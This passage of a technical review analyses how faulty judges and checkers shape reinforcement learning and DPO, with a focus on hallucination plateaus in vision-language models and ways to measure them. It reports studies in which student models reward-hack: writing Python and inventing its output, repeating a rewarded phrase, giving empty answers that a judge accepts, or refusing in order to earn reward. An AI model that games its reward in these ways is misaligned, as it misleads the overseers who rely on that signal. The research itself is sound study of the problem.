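If the judge's errors were random, so that it had a 15% chance of accepting any wrong answer, it would still accept about 15% of the wrong answers that remained after training. If that share rises instead, this suggests that the judge keeps accepting the same errors, although the share can also rise because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

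*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and judges in reinforcement learning, and several of its examples show this kind of drift. In *Variation in Verification*, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger, which means error-conditional agreement rose from 32% to 83%. That study compared different models, not stages of one model's training. In another study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria during training. Of the criteria it newly marked as met, the share it got wrong grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

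Preference pairs can also become harder to judge. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), a human expert ranked 80 pairs of coaching replies from four rounds of DPO training and agreed with the language-model judge on 62 of them. Agreement fell as the student improved. The suggested reason is that both replies in a pair had become competent and differed only subtly. However, each round had only 20 pairs, so the margin of error for a single round is about 18 percentage points.

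### Random errors and Youden's J

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student generates several answers to a question and a checker, usually a program, gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Researchers can study random errors by randomly reversing some of an accurate checker's verdicts.

On average, a right answer earns a reward of 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The difference is Youden's J, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction:

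$$J = (1-r) - a$$

It is 0.70 for judge A and 0.36 for judge B. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived its effect on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by its standard deviation. If p is the probability that the student answers a question wrongly, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

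Here t is training time, η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. Every factor on the right except J is positive, so errors decline if J is positive and increase if it is negative. A smaller positive J slows learning but does not change the end result. The last two factors are zero when p is 0 or 1, because training can't reinforce an answer that the student never produces.

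Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt. After two passes through the training data, the results were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
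| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order follows J, but the runs were too short to show whether the slower ones would eventually have caught up.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J, possibly because the student began with so few right answers. A checker that rejects 70% of right answers then gives very few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. If all questions were equally hard, the equation implies that training would start about 2.3 times as fast with this checker as with one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. For a student that is 80% accurate, training would instead start about 1.8 times as fast with the checker that accepts wrong answers. So this experiment is weak evidence that random false acceptances are worse for a good student.

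The hallucination rate can plateau even when the judge's errors are random. Preference training often penalizes the student for moving away from its starting point, and Rad and colleagues show that under such a penalty the error rate settles above zero even when J is positive. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that the judge shares the student's errors.

J is a poor guide to systematic errors because it averages over questions. On yes/no questions, a judge that always follows its own answer has J = 1 on each question it gets right and J = −1 on each question it gets wrong. Judge B's overall J is 0.36, but no single question has that value. Its verdicts push the student toward the right answer on 850 questions and toward the wrong one on 150.

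The equation also suggests why g may be low. If the student answers a question wrongly only 1% of the time, a false rejection changes its behavior more than a hundred times more slowly than it would if both answers were equally likely, so training may well end before the student learns the error.

J changes when errors are systematic. In the drift example, judge B's J falls from 0.36 to 0.04 after three rounds, so a forecast that kept the initial value would predict progress long after most of it had stopped.

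### Errors that the student can learn to produce

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so they could add errors to the checker and still measure the models' true accuracy throughout training.

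Some checkers reversed verdicts at random. Others wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, or wrongly accepted answers that were close to correct or contained a particular word. After up to 500 training steps, accuracy on new questions was:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
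| Rejects right answers that use a common formula style | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind with a checker that rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false rejections also tended to cause only a delay, because the student learned to avoid them. When a checker rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A visual judge's false rejections may be harder to avoid, because a judge that miscounts the cars on a train will reject the right number in any language.

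Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. With the rule that accepted near misses, the checker was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the student had little left to learn from and its accuracy plateaued. Error-conditional agreement rose for a different reason than in the drift example, because the student's errors were also moving into the accepted range.

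Rewarding the word "python" caused collapse because the student began writing Python code and inventing its output instead of doing the sum. "Certainly" usually came before an ordinary calculation, so rewarding it did less harm.

To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues measured how often the student produced the accepted pattern before training and how well the pattern went with right answers. For the second measure they averaged the true advantage over all answers containing the pattern. The advantage is the reward that an answer would get from the exact checker, relative to the other answers to the same question. A negative average means that answers with the pattern are worse than the rest. They then trained OLMo with checkers that accepted any answer containing a given three-word phrase, including these four:

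| Accepted phrase | Frequency before training | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases, "reason step by" and "let me verify", were correlated with wrong answers to about the same degree. The student produced "reason step by" often enough to learn that it was rewarded, and ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. It produced "let me verify" half as often and stopped using it during training. The last two phrases were correlated with right answers, so both became more common and led to a plateau.

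The same checker can be harmless to one student and ruin the training of another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker made no errors. The harm also depends on how consistently the checker errs, since the other student no longer learned to exploit the error when the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the training results. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right value, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo.

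These findings matter for shared errors because the student already makes those errors. Error-conditional agreement gives most weight to the errors the student makes most often, which training can also reinforce most easily. But it misses an error that the student rarely makes at first and learns to make because the judge rewards it. Developers should therefore measure agreement again during training.

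Using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly made the plateaus temporary. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The student usually kept producing the pattern the judge accepted, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Errors tied to particular questions

A keyword can earn a reward on any question, but a shared visual error usually earns one only on certain images, so the student can't exploit it everywhere. Gupta and Joshi find that errors of this kind tend to reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm, while errors that a student can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse.

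In an experiment by Zhu and Kang, the answer key contained the student's own mistakes, which closely resembles training under a judge that shares the student's errors. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were replaced this way, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

Even errors that repeat on the same question may do little harm if they follow no pattern across questions. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. The student probably learned from the correctly rewarded majority because nothing distinguished the reversed questions from the others. Shared visual errors are less likely to be scattered like this. If a judge miscounts whenever objects overlap, for example, the student can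 learn that pattern.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. The student, a small Qwen coding model, trained on 250 programming tasks with about three original tests each, which let some wrong programs pass. A second copy trained on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests each. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two copies differed by only 0.2 points (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7).

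The wrongly rewarded programs were common from the first steps and did not become more common later. The untrained model had produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than taught new ones. But the other copy, which was trained with better tests, gained almost nothing from them on new tasks. The forecast assumes that a student corrects every error its judge catches, which did not happen here. Only about half of the apparent errors were actually wrong programs, and the training was short, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer runs.

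Zhang could predict where the errors would occur by having the model write 16 programs for each task before training and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded code during training, but it did not predict how much accuracy the student would lose. A measurement of judge overlap could have the same limitation.

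A student that judges itself is the extreme case of shared errors. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared several ways to choose answers for DPO. Accuracy rose by 7.7% with a strong judge and 1.5% with the student as judge, and fell by 0.1% with random choices. The strong judge was presumably also more capable, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors. On school mathematics problems, the student's rankings correlated slightly negatively (−0.2) with the strong judge's. Training on the full ranking, not just the best and worst answers, left that student less accurate than before.

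Some results in the review don't fit the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. With one judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the student learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Measuring the judge alone could not have shown which of those runs would collapse.

Training with random rewards, for which J is zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is the training algorithm, test questions the model had already seen, or the model's strength. An improvement during training is therefore weak evidence that the judge's verdicts were informative.

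Gupta and Joshi also report that judges with at most 81% accuracy made a student worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. Judges A and B, at 85%, fall in between. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### When the true score falls again

The forecast ends in a plateau, but the true score can also fall while the judge's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in GPT-3-era language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which scores answers by predicting human preferences, in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and used them as judges.

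The researchers measured how far the student had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. With d as its square root, the true score R, measured from its starting value, followed one of two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

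The first applies when the student writes n answers and the judge picks the best, and the second to reinforcement learning. Each method has its own fitted constants α and β, and this β is not the one in DPO's loss. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the turning points:

$$d_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Beyond these points, further optimization lowers the true score. On the fitted curves, the entire gain is lost at twice the turning distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. Larger judges had a smaller β, so their turning points came later and at a higher true score.

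Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to the student moving toward answers unlike those the judge was trained on, where the judge's scores are less reliable. They show that under independent noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the true score still rises, though more slowly than the judge's, so such noise can't explain the decline.

In the two-judge example, the student's accuracy can also rise and then decline if it corrects its caught errors first and learns from false rejections later. This order is plausible because the student rarely gives wrong answers to questions it knows well. Its error rate could fall to about 3% under judge A, but only to about 12% under judge B, before climbing to 15% in both cases. Training too long would therefore do more harm under judge A, whose errors are less correlated with the student's.

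Shared errors may also have affected the measurement. Gao and colleagues warn that their reward models were correlated with one another, so the results might not transfer to human preferences. If the reward model that stands in for people accepts the same mistakes as the judge, the true score will seem to hold up better than it does.

DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar curves for it and two related methods. The researchers trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human summaries. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d did about equally well. Models allowed to move far from their starting point often performed best after only a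 quarter of the training data. A DPO model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs was only weakly related to the quality of its summaries, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

Part of the decline comes from DPO itself. Its loss depends only on the answers in the preference pairs, so training can raise the probability of answers outside those pairs. Suppose the data contains two contradictory verdicts, one for answer 1 over answer 2 and the other the reverse. A student that splits its probability equally between those two answers reaches the lowest possible loss, but so does one that nearly always gives a third answer. A hallucination rate that rises late in DPO training may therefore have little to do with the judge.

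Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed. The limit on K should therefore grow with log M. A lower limit wastes information in the data, and a higher one risks overoptimization.

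They tested how the best true score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the judge, by training small judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The score closely followed the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest judge. The score improves slowly on either curve, since 500 times as much data raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a student, and they used no human preferences.

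The limit describes a judge trained on too few comparisons. It assumes that the comparisons reflect the true ranking apart from independent noise, so more of them always help. If judge B supplied the comparisons, training on more of them would only reproduce B's recurring mistakes more accurately.

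## Does measured correlation predict when hallucination stops falling?

The simple forecast put the plateau at 3% of answers for judge A and 12% for judge B. Testing such a forecast would require one student and several judges of similar accuracy. A researcher would measure how much each judge's errors overlap with the student's, train a separate copy of the student under each judge until hallucination levels off, and have people check the answers along the way. A referee model could replace the people only if its errors were unrelated to the judges'. Every copy has to start from the same student, or a difference between plateaus could come from the students instead of the judges.

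No published study appears to have tested whether measured correlation predicts when hallucination stops falling in multimodal models. The best indirect evidence is a text experiment that measured similarity before training and gave each student four different supervisors, but it recorded only the final gain. The multimodal evidence is weaker. Several studies report hallucination after each round of training, but only one comes close to measuring how much the judge's errors overlapped with the student's.

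### Learning from a dissimilar supervisor

Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from the labels of a smaller model that already specializes in the task. They paired each of four small supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three larger students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the 12 pairs on each of 15 text classification tasks, for 180 runs. Before training, they measured the CAPA similarity between each supervisor and its student.

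Students gained more from supervisors that were less similar to them. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers held constant the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity then explained about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap had left unexplained. Average accuracy over all the runs was:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
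| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on the true labels | 86.3% |

The students outperformed their supervisors, so they did not simply copy them. When the supervisor got a test question wrong and the student trained on true labels got it right, the supervisor's student was right 71.9% of the time. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the supervisor's student was right 42.2% of the time. The supervisor evidently taught its student something that the true labels did not, which supports the idea that a supervisor with different errors can teach a student more.

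The supervisors in this study still differ from a visual judge, since they labeled text and never assessed a student's answer. The study measured the gain from one training run, and a judge that produces a large early gain may not make hallucination level off at a low rate. The study is also observational, and much of the variation in similarity was between tasks. A task on which student and supervisor differ may be easier to improve on for other reasons.

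### Students that judge themselves

RLAIF-V seems to show that overlap alone doesn't set the plateau. Yu and colleagues trained OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, on its own verdicts. People found hallucinations in 52.7% of its answers to 146 questions before training and in 35.6% afterwards. If overlap alone set the plateau, a model that judges itself should hardly improve.

The likely explanation is that OmniLMM had a harder task as student than as judge. As student, it wrote whole answers. For the judging, a separate language model split each answer into claims and turned each claim into a question such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" OmniLMM then gave a probability for yes and for no. The method preferred the answer with fewer claims for which no was more likely.

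A model describing an image continues its own text, so it may mention a clock because its previous sentence described a living room. A short question about the clock removes that context. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs, and 49.0% of the descriptions mentioned at least one object that wasn't there. They then asked the same model whether each invented object was in the image, and deleted the object if the model said no. This reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects to 36.0%.

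The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, so the model denied about 39% of the objects it had invented and confirmed about 61%. The 61% is its error-conditional agreement with itself, which is similar to judge B's with its student. The test covered only invented objects, so it does not show how often the model would deny real ones.

These figures allow a rough check of the forecast. If training removed every object that the model labels as absent and changed nothing else, 36.0% of the descriptions would still be faulty. Chen and colleagues also trained a self-rewarding version of LLaVA-1.5-7B for comparison, and it ended at 38.4%. The numbers are close, but this may be a coincidence, because there was only one run and the reward may have included outside information about which objects were present.

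Their main method certainly did. It asks the student whether each sentence mentions an absent object, but it also compares the finished description with the dataset's own list of objects. It then trains the student with DPO and repeats the process. The share of faulty descriptions fell as follows:

| Student | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 32.0% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
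| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |

The 7B model's rate fell well below 36.0%, probably because the object list caught invented objects that the model would have confirmed. In one-round tests, the sentence checks alone reduced its share of faulty descriptions only to 45.6%. The reward that used the object list reduced it to 44.0%, and the two together reduced it to 32.0%.

Both models made most of their progress in the first round. The 7B model's final drop of one percentage point is too small to distinguish from chance in a test of a few hundred images. It seems to have leveled off at a hallucination rate about five times the larger model's, although each model judged itself. Self-judging alone is therefore a poor guide to where a model will stop improving. Predicting that would require measuring the agreement separately for each model.

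*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses a different kind of self-judgment. Its reward for a sentence combines the probability the student assigns to it with a CLIP score for how well it matches the image. After three rounds, the share of faulty descriptions had fallen from 48.8% to 21.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 48.3% to 28.0% for the 13B version. The average improvement across all their benchmarks shrank from round to round, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as convergence.

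The CLIP judge's vision encoder matches the student's, so the judge should have the same blind spots. The fall in hallucination does not show that these shared blind spots are harmless, because the hallucination measure counts mentions of common objects, which CLIP usually recognizes. The measure would miss an error about which way a dog is facing. Paired images like those in MMVP would better test whether such errors survived.

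Zhou and colleagues also trained a self-rewarding version of LLaVA-1.5-7B without the CLIP score, and 24.0% of its descriptions were faulty at the end of training. Chen and colleagues' self-rewarding version of the same model started at almost the same rate but ended at 38.4%. In both cases the student and the judge were the same network, so similarity between the two cannot explain the gap. The studies differed in how the model judged answers and how it generated them, and either difference could have changed which errors the judge accepted.

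### One student under three judges

A direct test requires several judges, and an earlier version of the RLAIF-V paper comes closest to meeting that requirement. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B under three judges, one of which was LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, and measured how many of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Before this training, the rate was 53.6%.

| Judge | Judge checks separate claims | Judge scores whole answers |
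|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (the student itself) | 39.5% | 48.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 33.0% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 20.6% | 58.4% |

With separate claims, the student learned least when it was its own judge, as one would expect if shared errors limit training. But the judges also get larger down the table, so the same pattern would appear if larger judges were more accurate. Yu and colleagues did not measure overlap or follow these runs to a plateau.

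When the judges scored whole answers, the largest one lost its advantage, and training under it made hallucination worse. In the later version of the paper, people agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs that LLaVA-NeXT produced from separate claims, but with only 66.7% of those it produced from whole answers. They agreed with 90.0% of the pairs that OmniLMM produced from separate claims. These results are a strong reason to test a judge in the format that training will use.

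Yu and colleagues also trained four other models on the pairs that OmniLMM had written and judged. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. OmniLMM's verdicts may have corrected mistakes that only the other models made, but some of those models also had more hallucinations to remove.

Training seems to work better when the training answers contain errors that the student also makes. Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's detailed hallucination scores correlated negatively with those of Muffin and LLaVA-1.0, which had written about two-thirds of the answers in an older dataset of human corrections. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate was 28.5% after training on that dataset and 10.1% after training on pairs made from its own answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that the corrections helped less because they addressed mistakes the student seldom made. A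 developer would therefore want training answers that contain the student's errors and a judge that does not share them.

### Preferred answers that still hallucinate

A judge can correctly pick the better of two answers and still teach the student a hallucination, as happened when both answers about the train said it was traveling. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that many automated annotation methods only rank answers, so the better answer may still contain errors, and training then makes those errors more likely.

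The proposed remedy is a classifier that decides whether an answer contains any hallucination. The classifier is given the correct answer, so it depends less on its own vision. The student answers each question five times, and the method discards the question if all five answers contain hallucinations or none do. Otherwise, it uses the answer least likely to contain a hallucination as the preferred answer and the one most likely to as the rejected answer.

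Yu, Xu and colleagues tested the filter by training LLaVA-1.5-7B for a second round with and without it. After the first round, the model hallucinated on 50% of the 96 questions in the MMHal-Bench benchmark. The second round reduced this to 34% with the filter and raised it to 65% without it, although the unfiltered set was nearly twice as large. In the unfiltered pairs, some preferred answers contained hallucinations and some rejected answers contained none. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two faults.

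Good preference pairs do not guarantee much progress either. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses several open models to check and correct a student model's answers. To test whether the limits of those open models held the method back, the paper used GPT-4o to compare 500 corrected answers with the originals, and GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the corrected ones. Yet on one multimodal version of MMHal-Bench, training reduced the hallucination rate only from 58% to 56%. GPT-4o may have missed errors that the open models also missed, and a corrected answer can still contain hallucinations even if it is better than the original.

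### Judges that train themselves

So far the judge has either stayed fixed or been the student. A separate judge that also improved during training might begin to catch errors it used to accept. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge based on Llama-3.2-11B on examples it made itself. For long answers, the model inserted errors into some of its own descriptions. For short ones, it treated its most common answer as right and another as wrong. It then compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its reasoning only when it chose the intended answer both times.

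The judge's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for multimodal judges, rose from 38.3% to 53.8% over four rounds, after which further training brought little. Its accuracy on hallucination was less steady:

| Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30.4% | 36.2% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 51.4% |

Lin, Hu and colleagues measured the judge and did not train a student with it, so the leveling-off is in the judge's results, not in a student's hallucination. The method could also preserve shared errors. If the model consistently counts six cars on a train with four, its most common answer is six, and it learns to reward that answer. Even so, on visual questions and reasoning, training on the most common answers worked better than training on answers known to be correct, partly because it produced more usable examples.

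### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* tracks a reward and a separate quality score through training. The students were Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, they had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the response's form and strongly favored refusals. As the 2B model's reward rose, its quality score fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. The referee classified 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking, meaning they earned reward without doing the task.

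Larger models did better. At 32B, the share of reward hacking was 18.3%, but 54.9% of the responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning. A reward that also compared the response with a reference answer improved average quality at every size.

These rewards were mostly fixed rules that did not use the image, so they could not share the students' visual errors. A gap between reward and quality therefore shows only that the student has learned to produce outputs the reward scores incorrectly, not that a judge and student make the same visual errors.

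The study also introduces the newly rewarded failure rate. It takes the questions on which reinforcement learning raised the reward and asks how many of the new responses are failures:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}})$$

If this exceeds the failure rate over all responses, the gains in reward are concentrated on failures. This happened in several of the experiments, and the paper concludes that training actively creates failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that. Suppose a student describes a dog that isn't in the image both before and after training, but the second description is better formatted and earns more reward. The second description counts as a newly rewarded failure, although the student made the same error before training. To count only new failures, the measure would also have to require that the earlier response was right.

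The referee was Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model from the students' family. It may have missed errors that the whole family makes, in which case the true failure rates were higher. Missed errors cannot easily explain a falling quality score, but they could make a score level off too early or too high. In a separate experiment on charts, the same model served as both training judge and referee. The improvement it measured there is weak evidence, because any mistake it rewarded in training would also have passed the final check.

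### Other causes of a plateau

Shared errors are only one reason why hallucination might stop falling. If they are the cause, the judge should accept most of the remaining errors, and switching to a judge that rejects them should make hallucination fall again. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that shared errors are the cause, because the rate also rises during successful training. If the judge still rejects many of the remaining errors, something else is preventing the model from improving.

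**Overfitting.** If DPO makes wrong answers outside the preference pairs more likely, hallucination often falls and then rises again, and an earlier checkpoint does better under the same judge. If the judge rejects the new errors, the student did not learn them from the judge. Another test is to change β, which controls how close the student stays to its starting point. If changing only β moves the plateau, the judge did not set its level. This test should also track how much the student describes, because *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that lower β values reduced both hallucination and the share of real objects that the models mentioned.

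Hallucination may stop falling because the training data is stale. Preference pairs written before training contain mistakes that the student may no longer make. Yu and colleagues found that OmniLMM's progress stopped quickly when they generated its training pairs only once, but continued when they generated new ones in each round. Yu, Xu and colleagues found that using the student's own answers as the preferred ones led to a hallucination rate of 34% on MMHal-Bench, against 48% with reference answers from a dataset. They argue that training on an answer the student would almost never give can leave its usual wrong answer as the most likely one. To test for stale data, one can generate new answers from the current student and have the same judge assess them. If training on these makes hallucination fall again, the judge was not what stopped the improvement.

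**Too few informative pairs.** A short question gives a useful pair only if the student answers it both rightly and wrongly. If each of N answers is wrong with probability p, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

If each answer has probability p of being right, the chance that five independent answers include both right and wrong ones is 94% when p is 0.5 but only 23% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Useful pairs therefore become scarce as the student settles on an answer, right or wrong. People can check some of the questions for which the judge finds no difference between the answers. If the answers really are all right or all wrong, the remedy is to sample more answers per question or use new questions. If people find both right and wrong answers and the judge accepts them all, the judge is missing the errors.

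The student may be unable to see some details, whichever judge trains it. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to imitate 10,000 detailed descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of the student's descriptions that contained a hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. They conclude that the student learned to guess at details it could not perceive. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%, so the student probably also began to mention more objects. The experiment used imitation, not preference training.

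Training a copy of the student on human-verified labels would help show whether hallucination stops falling because of the student's visual limits or the judge's errors. If the copy's hallucination rate stops at the same level on new images, the judge's errors are probably not the cause. If it falls much lower, the difference is roughly the amount of hallucination due to those errors. In Goel and colleagues' text experiment, the corresponding difference was 3.8 percentage points. Visual limits restrict how much the student can describe correctly more than how far its hallucination can fall, because it can learn not to mention details it cannot detect.

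A measured hallucination rate can level off because few of the errors the benchmark tests for remain. Yu and colleagues say that training has mostly eliminated the common object errors that several benchmarks measure. After training, their OmniLMM model mentioned absent objects in only 4.5% of its descriptions, but people still found hallucinations in 35.6% of its answers to a broader set of questions. If people find that hallucination is still falling on harder images, the plateau is due to the benchmark.

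### Repeated measurement as a stopping signal

Because the overlap changes during training, a developer can measure it again at each checkpoint, using images the student does not train on. Human reviewers can then check accepted and rejected answers to divide the hallucination rate into errors the judge accepts and errors it rejects.

Suppose three runs have all stalled at a hallucination rate of 14%. The table gives the two kinds of error as shares of all answers, at the previous checkpoint and the current one:

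| | Errors the judge accepts | Errors the judge rejects | Likely explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Run 1 | 12% → 12% | 2% → 2% | The judge has little left to correct |
| Run 2 | 5% → 5% | 9% → 9% | The judge catches most errors, but training does not remove them |
| Run 3 | 10% → 12% | 4% → 2% | New errors that the judge accepts are replacing the old ones |

In run 1, more training under the same judge could remove at most two percentage points, unless corrections on some images carry over to others. It makes sense to stop training or change the judge. In run 2, a new judge would probably not help much, and the developer should look for stale pairs, overfitting or visual limits. Run 3 is the most worrying because the change doesn't show in the total. If the change continued, the student would get worse while the judge's score rose.

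One comparison between checkpoints is rarely enough, because with about 700 accepted answers checked at each, the margin of error for the accepted errors is around two percentage points. The increase in run 3 could therefore be chance. Using the same images each time makes changes easier to detect. Lin, Hu and colleagues' judge lost ten points of accuracy on hallucination in its third round, then regained most of them. They trained until a benchmark had improved by less than 1% over three rounds in a row, and a similar delay would keep a developer from stopping at the first bad result.

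The developer can save human effort by watching the judge's rejection rate, which requires no extra work. When the rate stops falling, either the remaining rejections are mostly false or training has stopped responding to the true ones, and it is worth having people check which. The rate also falls when the student learns to produce errors that the judge accepts, so a steady fall does not prove progress, and some human checks should follow a fixed schedule.

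A version of the newly rewarded failure rate can detect that problem. Suppose the judge's score has risen since the last checkpoint on 300 of 1,000 questions, and people find hallucinations in 60 of those 300 answers (20%) but in only 120 of all 1,000 (12%). The judge's score has then risen more often on answers with hallucinations than on those without. The developer should also count how many of the 60 questions the student had previously answered correctly. If many, training is adding errors, and an earlier checkpoint is probably better.

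The same judge should check the answers throughout a run. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), three models checked the same answers about satellite and aerial images for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 found noticeably more reasoning errors than Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3-Max, so changing the judge partway through a run could create or hide a plateau in the measured hallucination rate. The developer should also keep a separate set of images that isn't used to decide when to stop. The lowest measured rate is often partly due to luck, so that checkpoint's rate on new images will tend to be higher.
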